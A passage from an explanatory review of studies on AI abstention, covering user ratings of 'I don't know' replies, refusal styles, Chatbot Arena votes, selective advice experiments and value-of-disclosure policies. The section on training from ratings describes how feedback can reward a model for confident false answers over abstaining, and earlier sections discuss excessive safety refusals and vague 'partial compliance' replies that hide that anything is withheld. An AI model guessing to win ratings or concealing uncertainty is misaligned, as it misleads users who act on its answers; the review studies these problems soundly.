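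The survey wording also lowered the ratings for abstentions, because it asked participants how satisfied they were "with the AI's answer" and an abstention doesn't contain one. The system also abstained equally often on every question, including the one about swallowing gum, which participants probably expected any assistant to handle. They might rate an abstention higher if the question were about an obscure point of tax law.

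### Giving a reason, and abstaining often

When the system rarely abstained, giving a reason raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. When it abstained four times, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not a significant increase. The difference between these two effects was significant. Without a reason, people rated rare and frequent abstentions almost the same, but both scores were so close to the minimum of 1 that they had little room to fall.

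Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations can't make up for abstaining too often. Repetition could also explain the result. The system gave only two reasons for abstaining, so people who saw two abstentions saw each reason once, and people who saw four saw each reason twice. The second "I found conflicting information" may have sounded like a stock excuse. An experiment with four abstentions and four different reasons, each specific to its question, would separate the effect of frequency from that of repetition. The bookkeeper would probably be more patient with "I can't tell whether a skylight counts as part of the roof", which tells her what to look up.

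The experiment also can't show how many abstentions are too many. The researchers based the higher rate, 22%, on how often one model had refused harmless prompts in a test of excessive safety refusals. Models can abstain much more often for lack of knowledge. In another test the researchers mention, a version of Llama 3.1 made the fewest errors when it answered, but declined 57% of the questions that had an answer.

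People's dislike of individual abstentions hardly affected their opinion of the system. They rated the system that always answered 0.09 points higher than the ones that abstained, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.28. This agrees with the text-labelling experiment, which found no loss of credibility. The sample here was large enough to rule out an average drop in rating of more than about 0.3 points. In both experiments, however, people never found out how often the system was wrong.

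### No extra credit for the remaining answers

Nahar and colleagues found no sign that occasional abstention makes a system seem more selective and its other answers more believable. Participants rated the answers about equally accurate whether the system abstained never, twice or four times, and abstaining didn't make them think the AI was more confident in those answers. Nahar and colleagues take this to mean that users "do not automatically recognize caution as discernment".

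The system in this experiment withheld equal numbers of correct and false answers, so half of the remaining answers were false in every group. Participants who thought the abstaining system's answers were no more accurate were right. If the system had withheld four false answers and no correct ones, nine of its 14 remaining answers (64%) would have been correct, and people might have noticed the improvement.

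The result is mildly reassuring because it suggests that a system can't gain unearned trust just by declining now and then. It leaves open whether users give due trust to a system that abstains on the right questions. The developer could also tell users how often the system's answers are right.

### Need for cognitive closure

People differ in their need for cognitive closure, psychologists' term for wanting a definite answer and disliking ambiguity. Nahar and colleagues measured this need before the task with six statements, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." They expected people with a high need for closure to be especially dissatisfied with abstentions.

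That prediction failed. People with a low need for closure (one standard deviation below average) rated their satisfaction 1.96 points higher for answers than for abstentions, and people with a high need (one standard deviation above average) rated it 1.93 points higher. Nearly everybody disliked the abstentions, which left little room for personality to affect the ratings.

The need for closure did predict how people judged the system as a whole. People with a high need gave the system that always answered a rating 0.41 points higher than the systems that abstained. People with a low need rated it 0.24 points lower, though that difference wasn't significant. The average difference is therefore near zero even though some users do rate a system lower for abstaining.

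People with a high need for closure were also slightly worse at telling correct answers from false ones. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people with a low need for closure. A developer who lowered the threshold for answering to please them would send more errors to the users who are less likely to spot them. Giving reasons for abstaining may suit them better. At the end of the session, those who had been given reasons viewed AI abstentions in general about half a point less negatively than those who had not.

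### Styles of declining

Earlier research looked at how a system should word its decision to decline. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) ran one study on requests that a model lacked the ability to fulfil and another on requests that policy ruled out. In both, they compared a brief denial with factual, opinionated and "diverting" ones. People found the brief denial the most frustrating and the least useful, and generally liked the diverting style.

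In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied only safety refusals. They gave 480 people a request and a motive for making it, such as asking for classic jokes either for a light-hearted book or to offend somebody. Participants then rated one of five kinds of response. They liked a full answer best, even when the motive was malicious, and a bare refusal least. Refusals with an explanation or an offer of related information fell in between.

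Users most liked the type of refusal that Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, a deliberately vague reply that stays on topic, with no mention that anything is being withheld. It lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a bare refusal did.

Explaining and offering related information should also work for abstentions, but partial compliance suits them poorly. A vague answer serves the purpose of a refusal because it keeps dangerous details from the user. When a model abstains, though, the user needs to know that her question is still open. If the bookkeeper asks about the skylight and gets a pleasant paragraph on how improvements are usually treated, she may believe she has her answer. She would probably also rate that paragraph above "I can't tell", so ratings can favour vagueness as well as guessing.

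People seem to resent refusals more than abstentions. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see responses from two models and pick the better one or declare a tie. A classifier with 88% accuracy in testing sorted each response by whether and why the model had declined.

| Response | Won | Lost | Tied |
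|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer that mentions a limitation | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Declined for lack of ability or information | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refused on ethical grounds | 8% | 51% | 41% |

The third row includes abstentions, but also cases such as a model declining to give today's gold price because it has no live data. After adjusting for the models involved and for features such as length, Pasch found that declining for lack of ability or information lowered the chance of winning by 21 percentage points, while answering but mentioning a limitation lowered it by 10. Among responses that declined for lack of ability or information, longer ones didn't do significantly better, but those closer to the prompt's wording did slightly better.

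### What training on ratings would reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer collects people's judgements of a model's responses, usually trains a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgements, and then adjusts the first model so that its responses score well. Nahar and colleagues warn that this process can train a model to guess if people prefer a false answer to no answer.

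The threshold rule shows how strong the incentive would be. On the rule's point scale, a correct answer is worth 1 and an abstention is worth 0. If we convert the satisfaction ratings from the group with two unexplained abstentions to that scale (3.75 for a correct answer, 1.23 for an abstention), a false answer, rated 2.98, is worth about +0.7. Because errors gain points instead of losing them, the model would score highest by always answering, however unsure it was. Kalai and colleagues criticised tests that set the penalty for errors at zero, and these ratings are worse because they reward errors. Even when the system gives a reason for its rare abstentions, a false answer is still worth about 0.6.

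Average satisfaction would fall even if a system abstained only when its answer would have been false. For example, if a system with nine correct and nine false answers replaced four of the false ones with unexplained abstentions, its average would fall from 3.38 to about 3.0. Users may also give higher ratings to answers that sound confident. Among false answers, those that people thought the AI was more confident about tended to satisfy them more, with a correlation of about 0.5.

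Telling raters which answers are false would not be enough to fix this. Even if they gave every false answer the lowest score, 1, and rated everything else as before, a model would score higher on average by guessing than by abstaining without a reason whenever its answer had more than about an 8% chance of being right. If it gave a reason for abstaining, the threshold would be about 33%. The assistant would still give its answer about the roof, which has a 60% chance of being right. For the threshold to be sensible, raters would also have to value abstentions more, or the developer would have to score correctness separately and set the penalty for errors directly. Nahar and colleagues recommend measuring the correctness of answers, the appropriateness of abstentions and users' reactions separately.

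The reward model may also misrepresent raters' preferences. Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models and GPT-4o as a judge, and found that they often gave the lowest score among refusals to partial compliance, the kind people liked best. Several gave bare refusals top scores when the user's motive was malicious, so training can evidently produce a reward model that scores declining highly in some situations. But these were safety cases, and they don't show whether the same reward models would score an honest "I don't know" above a wrong answer.

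### Ratings without consequences

The experiment by Nahar and colleagues left out most of what makes an abstention useful. Participants hadn't chosen the questions and were paid $2.94 whatever they believed. They had no decision to make, so a false answer had no consequences that an abstention could have prevented. An abstention disappointed them right away, but they learned only at the end that the researchers had planted false answers.

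The Chatbot Arena votes partly address this objection, because those users had entered their own prompts and still seldom voted for a model that declined. But Pasch didn't check whether the winning answers were correct, and many users may not have known whether they were. We therefore can't tell from the votes how often a model that abstained lost to one that answered incorrectly.

Higher stakes alone might not change the ratings much. In the film experiments, people whose pay depended on their accuracy still got most of the questions wrong when they had the AI's answers. The bookkeeper can't mark a system down for a false answer until she learns it was false, and she may have rated the system long before the tax office writes to her.

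People approve of abstaining when asked about it in general terms. At the end of the session, participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment gave an average of 4.12 out of 5 to the statement that it is more ethical for an AI to refuse than to risk false information. They gave 3.72 to feeling reassured when an AI admits its limits, and only 3.03 to preferring some answer over none. Agreeing with a principle is easy, but these figures suggest that people might rate an abstention quite differently if they could see the false answer they would otherwise have received.

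A simple follow-up could test this with the same 18 responses. Half of the participants would see the correct answer before rating their satisfaction, along with the withheld answer whenever the AI abstained. In a second version, people could make a paid decision first and rate the response after learning the result. If they still preferred false answers to abstentions, the problem would be what people want from an assistant. If they now preferred abstentions, developers could fix much of the problem by collecting ratings later, once users know how the answer turned out.

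## Self-rated experts and novices under selective advice

A low rating for an abstention doesn't show how the user will treat the assistant's next answer. The bookkeeper may dislike being told "I can't tell" and then take the next answer more seriously, or she may stop listening to the assistant. In a preregistered experiment with 455 people, Wolczynski and colleagues found that the reaction depended on how expert people thought they were.

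### Eight financial decisions

Participants made eight decisions about topics such as credit cards, retirement savings and stock valuation. For each one, they picked from four or five options, rated their confidence, read a message from an AI and gave a final answer. They never found out whether they were right. The researchers had prepared the advice with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so each recommendation was a fixed text, typically of 150 to 250 words.

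The researchers told 213 participants that the AI would advise on every decision. They told the other 242 that it would offer recommendations "only when they would be highly valuable to you". The second group saw "No advice available." on two of the four tasks from the third to the sixth. This message differs somewhat from "I don't know", because the instructions presented withholding advice as a deliberate policy and didn't mention any lack of knowledge.

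A real assistant would withhold its least certain answers, which would raise the quality of the rest, and people might follow more of its advice because it was better. In this study, the two tasks without advice were chosen at random and all the advice was sound, so better advice can't explain any change in behaviour.

Every task had two good options. One task, for example, asked how to invest $20,000 of retirement savings for 30 years, and the good options were a fund that adjusts its investments over time and a 60/40 split between stock and bond funds. If a participant had already picked one, the AI could recommend the other without giving bad advice.

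On the last two tasks, the AI always recommended a good option that the participant hadn't chosen, so everyone had a recommendation to accept or reject, however good their first answer was. The researchers measured acceptance on these two tasks, counting a switch to the recommended option as acceptance. By then, one group had experienced the AI's abstentions, but both groups were getting advice on the same terms.

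Before starting, participants rated themselves from 1 to 5 on three statements, such as "I know how to make complex financial decisions." The researchers required no qualifications and classed the 115 people who averaged above 3.67 as experts.

### Opposite reactions

| Group | Followed advice, tasks 7–8 | First answer right, tasks 7–8 | Final answer right, tasks 7–8 | Final answer right, tasks 3–6 |
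|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts, constant advice | 38.2% | 65% | 78% | 85% |
| Self-rated experts, selective advice | 53.3% | 71% | 87% | 82% |
| Others, constant advice | 73.4% | 61% | 90% | 93% |
| Others, selective advice | 68.1% | 60% | 85% | 84% |

Selective advice raised acceptance by 15.1 percentage points among self-rated experts and lowered it by 5.3 points among everyone else. The difference between these effects was significant (p = 0.027, or 0.016 after adjusting for factors such as initial confidence). The drop among non-experts was not significant, and the published coefficients imply a p-value of about 0.07 for the unadjusted rise among experts, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The evidence that the two groups reacted differently is therefore stronger than the evidence that acceptance changed in either group.

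Overall, participants followed about 64% of the advice under either policy. A developer who compared the two policies without asking about expertise would have concluded that abstaining made no difference. The effects cancelled so closely partly by accident, because the researchers had recruited extra people with trading accounts and extra people with little involvement in household finances.

The result also depends on the cut-off for counting someone as an expert. When the researchers lowered it, the difference between the groups shrank and was no longer significant. The difference grew as they raised the cut-off, and was largest when only the 30 most confident people counted as experts. Selective advice seems to suit people who are very confident, rather than everyone whose confidence is slightly above average.

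Following more advice didn't necessarily mean better decisions overall. Because all the advice was sound, abstaining could only take away help. Across the last six tasks combined, self-rated experts were right about 83% of the time with constant advice and 84% with selective advice, so their greater acceptance roughly made up for the missing advice. The other participants were right 92% of the time with constant advice but only 84% with selective advice.

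On the last two tasks alone, experts with selective advice finished nine points ahead of those with constant advice. But they were already six points ahead before seeing any advice, so the advice itself added little to their lead. After adjusting for initial correctness and other factors, the researchers still found that the effect of selective advice on final accuracy differed significantly between experts and others.

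### Declining acceptance under constant advice

To test whether selective advice raised experts' acceptance or kept it from falling, Wolczynski and colleagues looked at tasks that self-rated experts had first got wrong. They compared acceptance on these tasks before and after the advisor first abstained for each person or, with constant advice, first gave a recommendation in place of an abstention.

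| Self-rated experts who were first wrong | Followed advice before | Followed advice after |
|---|---|---|
| Constant advice | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| Selective advice | 60.6% | 67.2% |

The 25.8-point gap in the last column is significant, but the decline with constant advice is not quite significant (p = 0.08). The percentages are based on few answers, with 17 of 30 before and 24 of 58 after under constant advice, and 20 of 33 before and 41 of 61 after under selective advice.

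Wolczynski and colleagues conclude that abstaining preserves experts' willingness to listen but doesn't increase it. That may be right, but the last two tasks came from a separate set of scenarios, and participants did worse on them. If people would have followed less advice on those tasks anyway, selective advice did raise acceptance. Telling these two explanations apart would require showing the same scenarios early to some participants and late to others.

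There is some evidence from real work that professionals tire of advice. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in three departments. In two, the radiologists stopped using the AI's recommendations because they found dealing with them too demanding.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined how 112 primary care clinicians responded to about 1.3 million automated reminders, such as those for vaccinations and cancer screening. With each additional reminder per visit, the chance that a clinician would accept one fell by 30%. It also fell as the proportion of repeated reminders for the same patient rose.

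But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time. The number of reminders seems to have mattered more than how long clinicians had been seeing them. However, clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more of the other reminders, which doesn't fit even that explanation. The records are observational, so clinicians who got many reminders may have differed from the rest in ways the analysis missed.

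### The effort of reconciling advice

Wolczynski and colleagues think selective advice spares confident users some mental effort. A user with a firm view has to compare it with every recommendation and decide which to trust, and after enough of these comparisons she may stop making them. Less confident users have less to reconcile, and an abstention leaves them with the harder job of deciding alone.

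After the last task, participants rated their agreement with three statements, such as "It was difficult to assess when to rely on the AI", on a scale from 1 to 5. Among self-rated experts, the average burden rating was 2.64 with constant advice and 2.14 with selective advice. Among the other participants, it was 2.81 under both policies. The effect was significantly larger for experts than for the others. Since the researchers assigned people to the two policies at random, selective advice probably caused the experts' lower ratings.

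It is less clear that the lower burden led experts to follow more advice. The researchers estimated this with a mediation analysis, which combines the effect of selective advice on burden with the association between burden and acceptance. The indirect effect was about 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.2), or about 15% of the total 15-point rise. At the same rate, even a fall in burden from 2.64 to the minimum of 1 would raise acceptance by only about 7.5 points. The three-question burden scale is imprecise, so the real link could be stronger, but most of the effect remains unexplained.

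The paper nevertheless says that burden accounts for the effect, partly because the estimated direct effect of selective advice was almost zero once burden was included. But this estimate came from a model with a single direct effect for experts and everyone else. Selective advice had almost no overall effect on acceptance across all participants, because the rise among experts and the fall among the others cancelled out. The direct effect would therefore have been close to zero even if burden had played no part.

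Another problem is that participants rated the burden after deciding whether to follow the last two recommendations. Rejecting both might have raised the rating by making the AI seem hard to deal with in hindsight. The research-methods blog Data Colada lists such reverse causality and omitted influences among the weaknesses of mediation analysis. Irritation with the AI, for example, could make people both reject its advice and call it demanding.

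Random assignment doesn't solve this, because the researchers randomised the advice and not the burden. In *That's a Lot to Process! Pitfalls of Popular Path Models*, Rohrer, Hünermund and Arslan (2022) trace the assumptions behind models like this one, which combine mediation with differences between groups. Wolczynski and colleagues acknowledge the timing and say their result is consistent with the burden explanation but doesn't demonstrate it.

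A better test would vary the effort directly by giving some self-rated experts a one-line recommendation on every task and others the full 200 words. If effort puts experts off, the short version should keep them listening even if the model never abstains.

### Other explanations

Wolczynski and colleagues checked five alternatives and found no support for any of them, but several of these checks involved too few people to be conclusive.

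One alternative explanation is that constant advice annoyed experts by contradicting them. To match the two abstentions, the AI advised people in the constant-advice group to switch to another good option on two tasks, even if their first answer was already good. Over the first six tasks, this group received an average of 3.05 recommendations to change their answer, compared with 1.02 for the selective-advice group. Confident people might reasonably conclude that an AI isn't very useful if it keeps telling them to change good answers.

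The researchers found no sign that experts who had received more disagreeing advice followed less advice later. On tasks they first got wrong, those who had received more disagreement followed 11 of 24 later recommendations, and those who had received less followed 13 of 34. But all of them had received the two disagreements built into the experiment, and any others arose from their own mistakes. The comparison is therefore between people who had made more and fewer mistakes, and it provides little evidence about the effect of being contradicted when right. The experiment needed a third group that got advice on every task, with confirmation whenever their first answer was good.

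The instructions may also have mattered, because they described any advice to the selective group as "high-confidence, high-value input". Before the first abstention, experts in the two groups followed advice at similar rates, which suggests that the instructions alone didn't change their behaviour. But that comparison includes only 63 answers, too few to rule out an effect as large as the one that appeared later. The abstentions may also have made the instructions' description of the advice more believable.

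Another possible explanation is that people value advice more when they get less of it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, found a strong effect of this kind. They asked 1,096 online workers to estimate the risk that defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. When an algorithm's estimate differed from their own, participants who saw it only on randomly chosen cases adopted it 68.3% of the time, compared with 30.5% for those who saw it on every case. Within the first group, people who happened to see fewer estimates were more likely to adopt them.

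These participants were lay people, but their reaction was the opposite of the small fall among the non-experts in the financial experiment. The tasks may explain the difference. Participants judged 50 similar defendants, and constant advice probably becomes tedious sooner in a long series than over eight varied financial decisions. As in the financial experiment, higher acceptance didn't guarantee better decisions. People who got advice at random made slightly less accurate predictions than those who always got it.

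Wolczynski and colleagues tested whether scarcity made advice seem more credible by checking whether selective advice raised experts' confidence in the AI's recommendations. They found no significant effect, which counts against that explanation but doesn't rule out that experts read the rarer advice more carefully. The researchers also found no evidence that selective advice changed people's confidence in their own first answers.

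### Perceived and actual expertise

The remaining explanation is that the self-rated experts reacted differently because they really were better at the tasks. When Wolczynski and colleagues replaced the self-ratings with people's accuracy on the early tasks, accuracy didn't predict how people reacted to selective advice. They conclude that perceived rather than actual competence affects these reactions. But a score based on two or six questions is a crude measure of ability, so the analysis could have missed a real effect.

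The two groups differed more in confidence than in skill. Over all eight tasks, self-rated experts got about 73% of their first answers right, compared with 70% for the others. Their average confidence was 73 out of 100, compared with 52. On this measure, the experts weren't especially overconfident as a group.

Self-ratings are also a poor guide to financial knowledge outside the experiment. In a 2024 survey reported in the FINRA Foundation's *Financial Capability in the United States*, 64% of 25,539 American adults rated their financial knowledge at 5 or higher on a scale from 1 to 7. Only 32% of this group correctly answered a question about how quickly compound interest doubles a debt, compared with 29% of all respondents. The gap was wider on a question about investment risk, which 49% of the group and 41% of all respondents answered correctly.

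Having a high opinion of themselves can also keep people from taking advice they need. Anderson and Baker surveyed LinkedIn members and found that self-perceptions drove the decisions of people with low financial literacy, and were associated with mistaken beliefs about financial products and less willingness to accept advice.

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) found a similar pattern with AI advice. Its 249 participants answered logic questions with advice from an AI that was right two-thirds of the time. People who overestimated their score on the first six questions switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people who judged their score correctly. The overestimators also got fewer answers right, 45% compared with 61%. The measure exaggerates the connection, because people who reject good advice score lower and are therefore more likely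 to have overestimated their score.

Actual expertise matters more when the advice can be wrong, which it never was in the financial experiment. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong suggestion without an explanation, the tutors chose wrongly 66% of the time and the online participants 75.5%. Without AI suggestions, the two groups didn't differ significantly. The tutors' experience seems to have protected them only a little from bad advice.

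### Adapting abstention to self-ratings

Wolczynski and colleagues recommend selective advice for confident, experienced users and consistent advice for people who depend on guidance. A developer could ask new users a few questions about their expertise and choose a policy based on their responses. This would probably suit many users' preferences, but its effect on their decisions would depend on which answers the assistant withheld and how skilled the users actually were.

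For self-rated experts, the experiment allows a rough calculation. On tasks they first got wrong, they followed 41.4% of the advice when it was constant and 67.2% when it was selective. If an assistant gives sound advice but withholds it at random on a share q of tasks, it will lead them to correct

0.672 × (1 − q)

of their errors. That is more than 0.414 only if q is below about 38%. An assistant that abstained on half of the tasks would leave them with more errors than one that always answered.

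Abstentions would mostly harm overconfident users. If the model abstained on half of the tasks, someone who gets 10 of 100 decisions wrong on their own would make about one more error than with constant advice, and someone who gets 50 wrong would make about four more, though both might give themselves the same rating. These figures rest on very few answers and assume that the acceptance rate doesn't change as abstentions become more frequent, but the increase in errors will be greatest for the people who make the most mistakes.

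Overconfident users reject a lot of good advice, but they could still benefit if abstaining on the right cases made them more receptive. The bookkeeper may rate herself highly because she handles roof repairs every week, yet have little idea how to treat a skylight. If the assistant stayed silent on the repairs, she might pay more attention to its advice on the skylight. If it abstained on both because she had called herself an expert, it would confirm her misplaced confidence. The experiment's instructions would make this worse, because they suggest that silence means she doesn't need help.

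Constant advice, by contrast, would include the answers the assistant is least sure of, and its errors would reach the people most inclined to accept them. The non-experts followed about seven in ten recommendations, which served them well only because every recommendation was sound. Among the clinicians who saw mostly wrong predictions, those with less training also seemed to suffer most. Users who lack confidence may prefer an assistant that always answers, but they also need protection from its bad answers.

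A developer could try to correct people's self-assessments instead of adapting to them. In a study by He and colleagues, some participants took a short tutorial that showed them their mistakes and explained the right answers. Those who had overestimated themselves went from 46% to 51% correct, which wasn't a significant improvement, while those who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% to 55%. Some of both changes is probably regression to the mean, because the researchers had grouped people by their first results. Even so, telling users who underestimate themselves how good they are may make them too quick to reject advice.

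An assistant can probably adapt better to a person's behaviour than to their questionnaire answers. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that people's tendency to over-rely on an AI stayed stable throughout its experiment, but personality measures barely predicted it. The paper suggests adjusting the assistance as people use it. But a record of how often the bookkeeper follows advice doesn't show whether she was right to follow it. To judge that, the assistant also needs to know how often she is right on her own, and on which kinds of question.

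Self-ratings could still help decide how the assistant presents its advice. A confident bookkeeper might get one line and a link to the guidance, while an unsure one might get a full explanation. The assistant would use the same evidence about accuracy to decide when to abstain for both. A confident bookkeeper who had overrated herself would then get a shorter answer about the skylight instead of none.

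## Advising only when the person would gain

If an assistant has data on how often the bookkeeper is right on her own, it can compare her expected error with and without its answer, and show the answer only when doing so lowers that error. This rule scores an abstention by how well she decides without the answer, whereas the plain threshold rule scores every abstention as zero.

### The break-even point

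Suppose the bookkeeper is right on 70% of questions like the one at hand. When the assistant shows an answer, she follows it 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise keeps her own. If the answer has probability a of being right, showing it makes her right with probability

0.8 × a + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.8a + 0.14.

If her accuracy is 70% when the assistant abstains, the assistant should speak when 0.8a + 0.14 > 0.7, which simplifies to a > 0.7. The 80% cancels out, as the switching rate did for the wildlife photographs.

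Now suppose that being told of an abstention lowers her accuracy to 65%. The condition becomes 0.8a + 0.14 > 0.65, so a only has to exceed 0.6375, or about 64%. An answer with a 66% chance of being right is then worth showing, even though she would do better if the assistant didn't exist. In general, if she is right with probability h on her own and h₀ after an abstention, and follows a share f of the answers, the assistant should speak when

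a > h − (h − h₀) / f.

The less she follows advice, the more her reaction to an abstention matters. With f = 0.4, the same drop in her accuracy to 65% would lower the break-even point to 57.5%. With the original f of 0.8, if an abstention made her more careful and raised her accuracy to 75%, the break-even point would be about 76%. Either reaction is plausible, since announced abstentions helped people judge wildlife photographs but led clinicians to miss more treatments.

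The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, and both accuracies have to apply to the question at hand, not to her work in general. It also assumes that she follows right and wrong answers equally often. Suppose instead that she follows 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and that her errors are unrelated to the assistant's. Advice then corrects her with probability a × 0.3 × 0.9 and misleads her with probability (1 − a) × 0.7 × 0.6, where a is the assistant's accuracy. With a neutral abstention, the break-even point falls from 70% to about 61%.

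### The value of disclosure

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, turn this comparison into a general rule. For a case x, let r₀(x) be a person's expected error if the system withholds its output and r₁(x) the expected error if it shows it. The value of disclosure (they call it the value of information) is

V(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x).

In the first version of the bookkeeper's example, V is 0.8 × (a − 0.7). An answer with a 90% chance of being correct has a value of 0.16, meaning 16 fewer errors per 100 such questions, and one with a 60% chance has a value of −0.08, meaning 8 more errors.

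Showing advice also takes up time and attention, so the system may have a budget B, the largest share of cases on which it can speak. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest expected error is to show the output whenever

V(x) ≥ max(0, q),

where q is the value that a share B of all cases exceed. The theorem assumes that V varies continuously, so that ties at the cut-off don't matter.

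The proof starts from the fact that a policy's average error equals the average error with no advice, minus the total value of the cases it shows divided by the number of all cases. To minimise the error, the system should pick the cases with the largest values and stop when it reaches its budget or the next value is negative. If five cases have values of 0.20, 0.10, 0.03, −0.05 and −0.12, a budget of 40% allows the first two. A budget of 80% allows four, but the system should show only three because the fourth value is negative.

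### Where model confidence goes wrong

A confidence threshold doesn't account for r₀, the person's accuracy without advice, so it can show answers that hurt and hide answers that would help. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure how to treat a roof patch, which the bookkeeper gets right 95% of the time on her own. It is 60% sure about a skylight, which she gets right 40% of the time. A 75% threshold shows the first answer and hides the second. If she follows 80% of the answers she sees and abstentions don't affect her accuracy, showing the first lowers her accuracy by 4 percentage points, and showing the second would have raised it by 16.

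Giacchetta and colleagues compared their method with a different confidence rule, which shows advice on the cases that are hardest for a classifier. That rule doesn't distinguish hard cases where advice helps from those where it misleads, and it always uses its whole budget. It is nearly the reverse of ordinary selective prediction, which gives a prediction only when the model is confident. Their results therefore don't show how much the new method would improve on the threshold that most designers would use.

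### Estimating the value from two groups

Nobody can observe V for a single decision, because a person either sees the advice or doesn't. The designer can estimate it by having some people judge cases with advice and others judge the same kinds of cases without it. One statistical model uses the features of a case to predict the error rate without advice, another predicts the error rate with advice, and the difference between the two predictions is the estimate of V.

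Giacchetta and colleagues refine this by splitting each error rate by the true answer. For an email that may be fraudulent, the predicted error is the chance that it is fraudulent times the chance that people misjudge a fraudulent email, plus the chance that it is legitimate times the chance that people misjudge a legitimate one. This helps because advice may fix one kind of mistake and cause the other. A single model that took "advice shown" as another input did much worse on emails. It estimated a small benefit from advice in almost every case, so it hardly ever withheld advice.

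The estimate is sound only if the people in the two groups are comparable, their assignment to advice is unrelated to how well they would do, and both groups cover every kind of case. A person's decision must also depend only on what the system shows for that case. Much of what experiments have found conflicts with this last condition. In the study by Noti and Chen, for example, people followed advice far more often when they saw it less often.

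The condition also brings back the assumption that abstention is neutral. The decisions without advice came from people who had no AI, so these decisions estimate h rather than h₀ in the bookkeeper's example. A designer could fix this by collecting the decisions from people who use the assistant and see its abstention message.

Estimation errors also weaken the guarantee. Suppose the estimated values have a typical (root-mean-square) error of e, and the estimated and ideal policies show advice in shares b and b* of cases. The estimated policy's error rate then exceeds the ideal policy's by at most e × √(b + b*). With e = 0.1 and both shares at 30%, the bound is nearly 8 percentage points, more than most of the possible gains.

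### Emails and noisy images

The researchers tested the method on existing data about human decisions. In one data set, 300 people had judged whether emails were fraudulent, some with a model's prediction and some without. In the other, people had sorted blurred images into 16 categories, either alone or with a list of likely labels designed to include the right one about 95% of the time. The people with and without lists came from different experiments, but the two groups seem comparable. When the list contained all 16 labels and so gave no help, people were right 77.1% of the time, compared with 76.5% for people without a list.

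| Advice | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on images |
|---|---|---|
| Never shown | 79% | 77% |
| Always shown | 76% | 85% |
| Selected by estimated value, best budget | 81% (budget of 30%) | 86% (budget of 90%) |

Advice hurt on emails and helped on images, and the selective policy did slightly better than the best fixed policy on both. Its lead amounts to only about four of the 200 test emails and two of the 241 test images. On emails, it did slightly worse than never showing advice when its budget was 70% or more, because it then showed predictions that it had wrongly estimated would help.

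### When people choose for themselves

Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two live experiments, with 272 people judging emails and 273 judging images. Each person judged 20 items. In half the groups, participants could press a button to ask for the AI's advice, up to 6 or 14 times. In the other groups, the learned policy chose when to show the advice, within the same limits.

| | Emails, person chooses | Emails, policy chooses | Images, person chooses | Images, policy chooses |
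|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times advice appeared, limit of 6 | 3.9 | 5 | 3.7 | 6 |
| Times advice appeared, limit of 14 | 6.4 | 9 | 6.0 | 14 |
| Correct answers | 83% | 82% | 77% | 80% |
| Answers that matched the advice | 96% | 85% | 93% | 91% |

The policy produced a significant gain on images but no significant difference on emails. The gain on images may not mean that the policy chose better moments to advise, because it also gave much more advice. With the limit of 14, participants asked for help on an average of 6 images, while the policy gave it on 14. In the earlier data, advice on every image raised accuracy by about 8 points, so advice on 8 more images out of 20 should add about 3 points even if those images were chosen at random. The two groups actually differed by 3 points.

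Participants had a reason to ask sparingly, since the five most accurate would win a bonus and ties went to whoever had made fewer requests. Their choices also had little in common with the policy's. With the limit of 6, 40% of their requests on images were for items the policy would have picked, compared with the 30% expected by chance. On emails, the figures were 31% and 25%.

On emails, people followed the advice less when they hadn't asked for it. Giacchetta and colleagues suggest that this may explain the lack of a gain, and calculate that accuracy would have been 85% instead of 82% if everyone had adopted the AI's label whenever the policy showed it. But even 85% isn't significantly better than the 83% accuracy of people who chose for themselves.

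The policy also seems to have been poor at choosing which emails to give advice on. Advice had improved earlier participants' accuracy on about 40% of the emails the policy picked with the smaller budget and 30% of those it passed over. The gap was much clearer for images, at 25% and 7%. These percentages are noisy because few people had judged each item, but poor selection may be a simpler reason why the policy helped with images and not with emails.

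The gap between 96% and 85% may reflect who received the advice rather than resentment of unrequested advice. People who ask for help are probably unsure and therefore likely to accept it, while the policy also gave advice to people who had already made up their minds. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, answers shown automatically reduced "I don't know" responses about as much as answers people had asked for. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give everyone the button, then show the advice to a random half of those who press it and a random half of those who don't.

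The wording of the abstentions could have mattered too. When the policy withheld advice, participants saw the message "The AI system determined that assistance is not required for this email." They could well have taken this to mean the email was easy and looked at it less carefully. But the policy had only estimated that advice wouldn't help, which can also be the case when an email is hard and the AI would get it wrong.

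### Advice triggered by the person's first answer

The policy on emails and images made its choice without any information about what the person thought. In their experiment on pretrial release, Noti and Chen also tested a policy that used the person's first answer. After a participant estimated a defendant's risk, the system compared that estimate with the algorithm's and decided whether to reveal the algorithm's estimate.

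To build the policy, the researchers labeled 6,250 unaided estimates from an earlier experiment by whether the algorithm had been closer to the truth. They trained a classifier on an enlarged version of these data to predict the label from the defendant's details, the algorithm's estimate and the person's estimate. The policy therefore predicts whether the algorithm or the person is likely to be closer, but not whether the person will follow the advice. By the break-even calculation, this is the right test as long as people follow good and bad advice equally often and abstentions are neutral.

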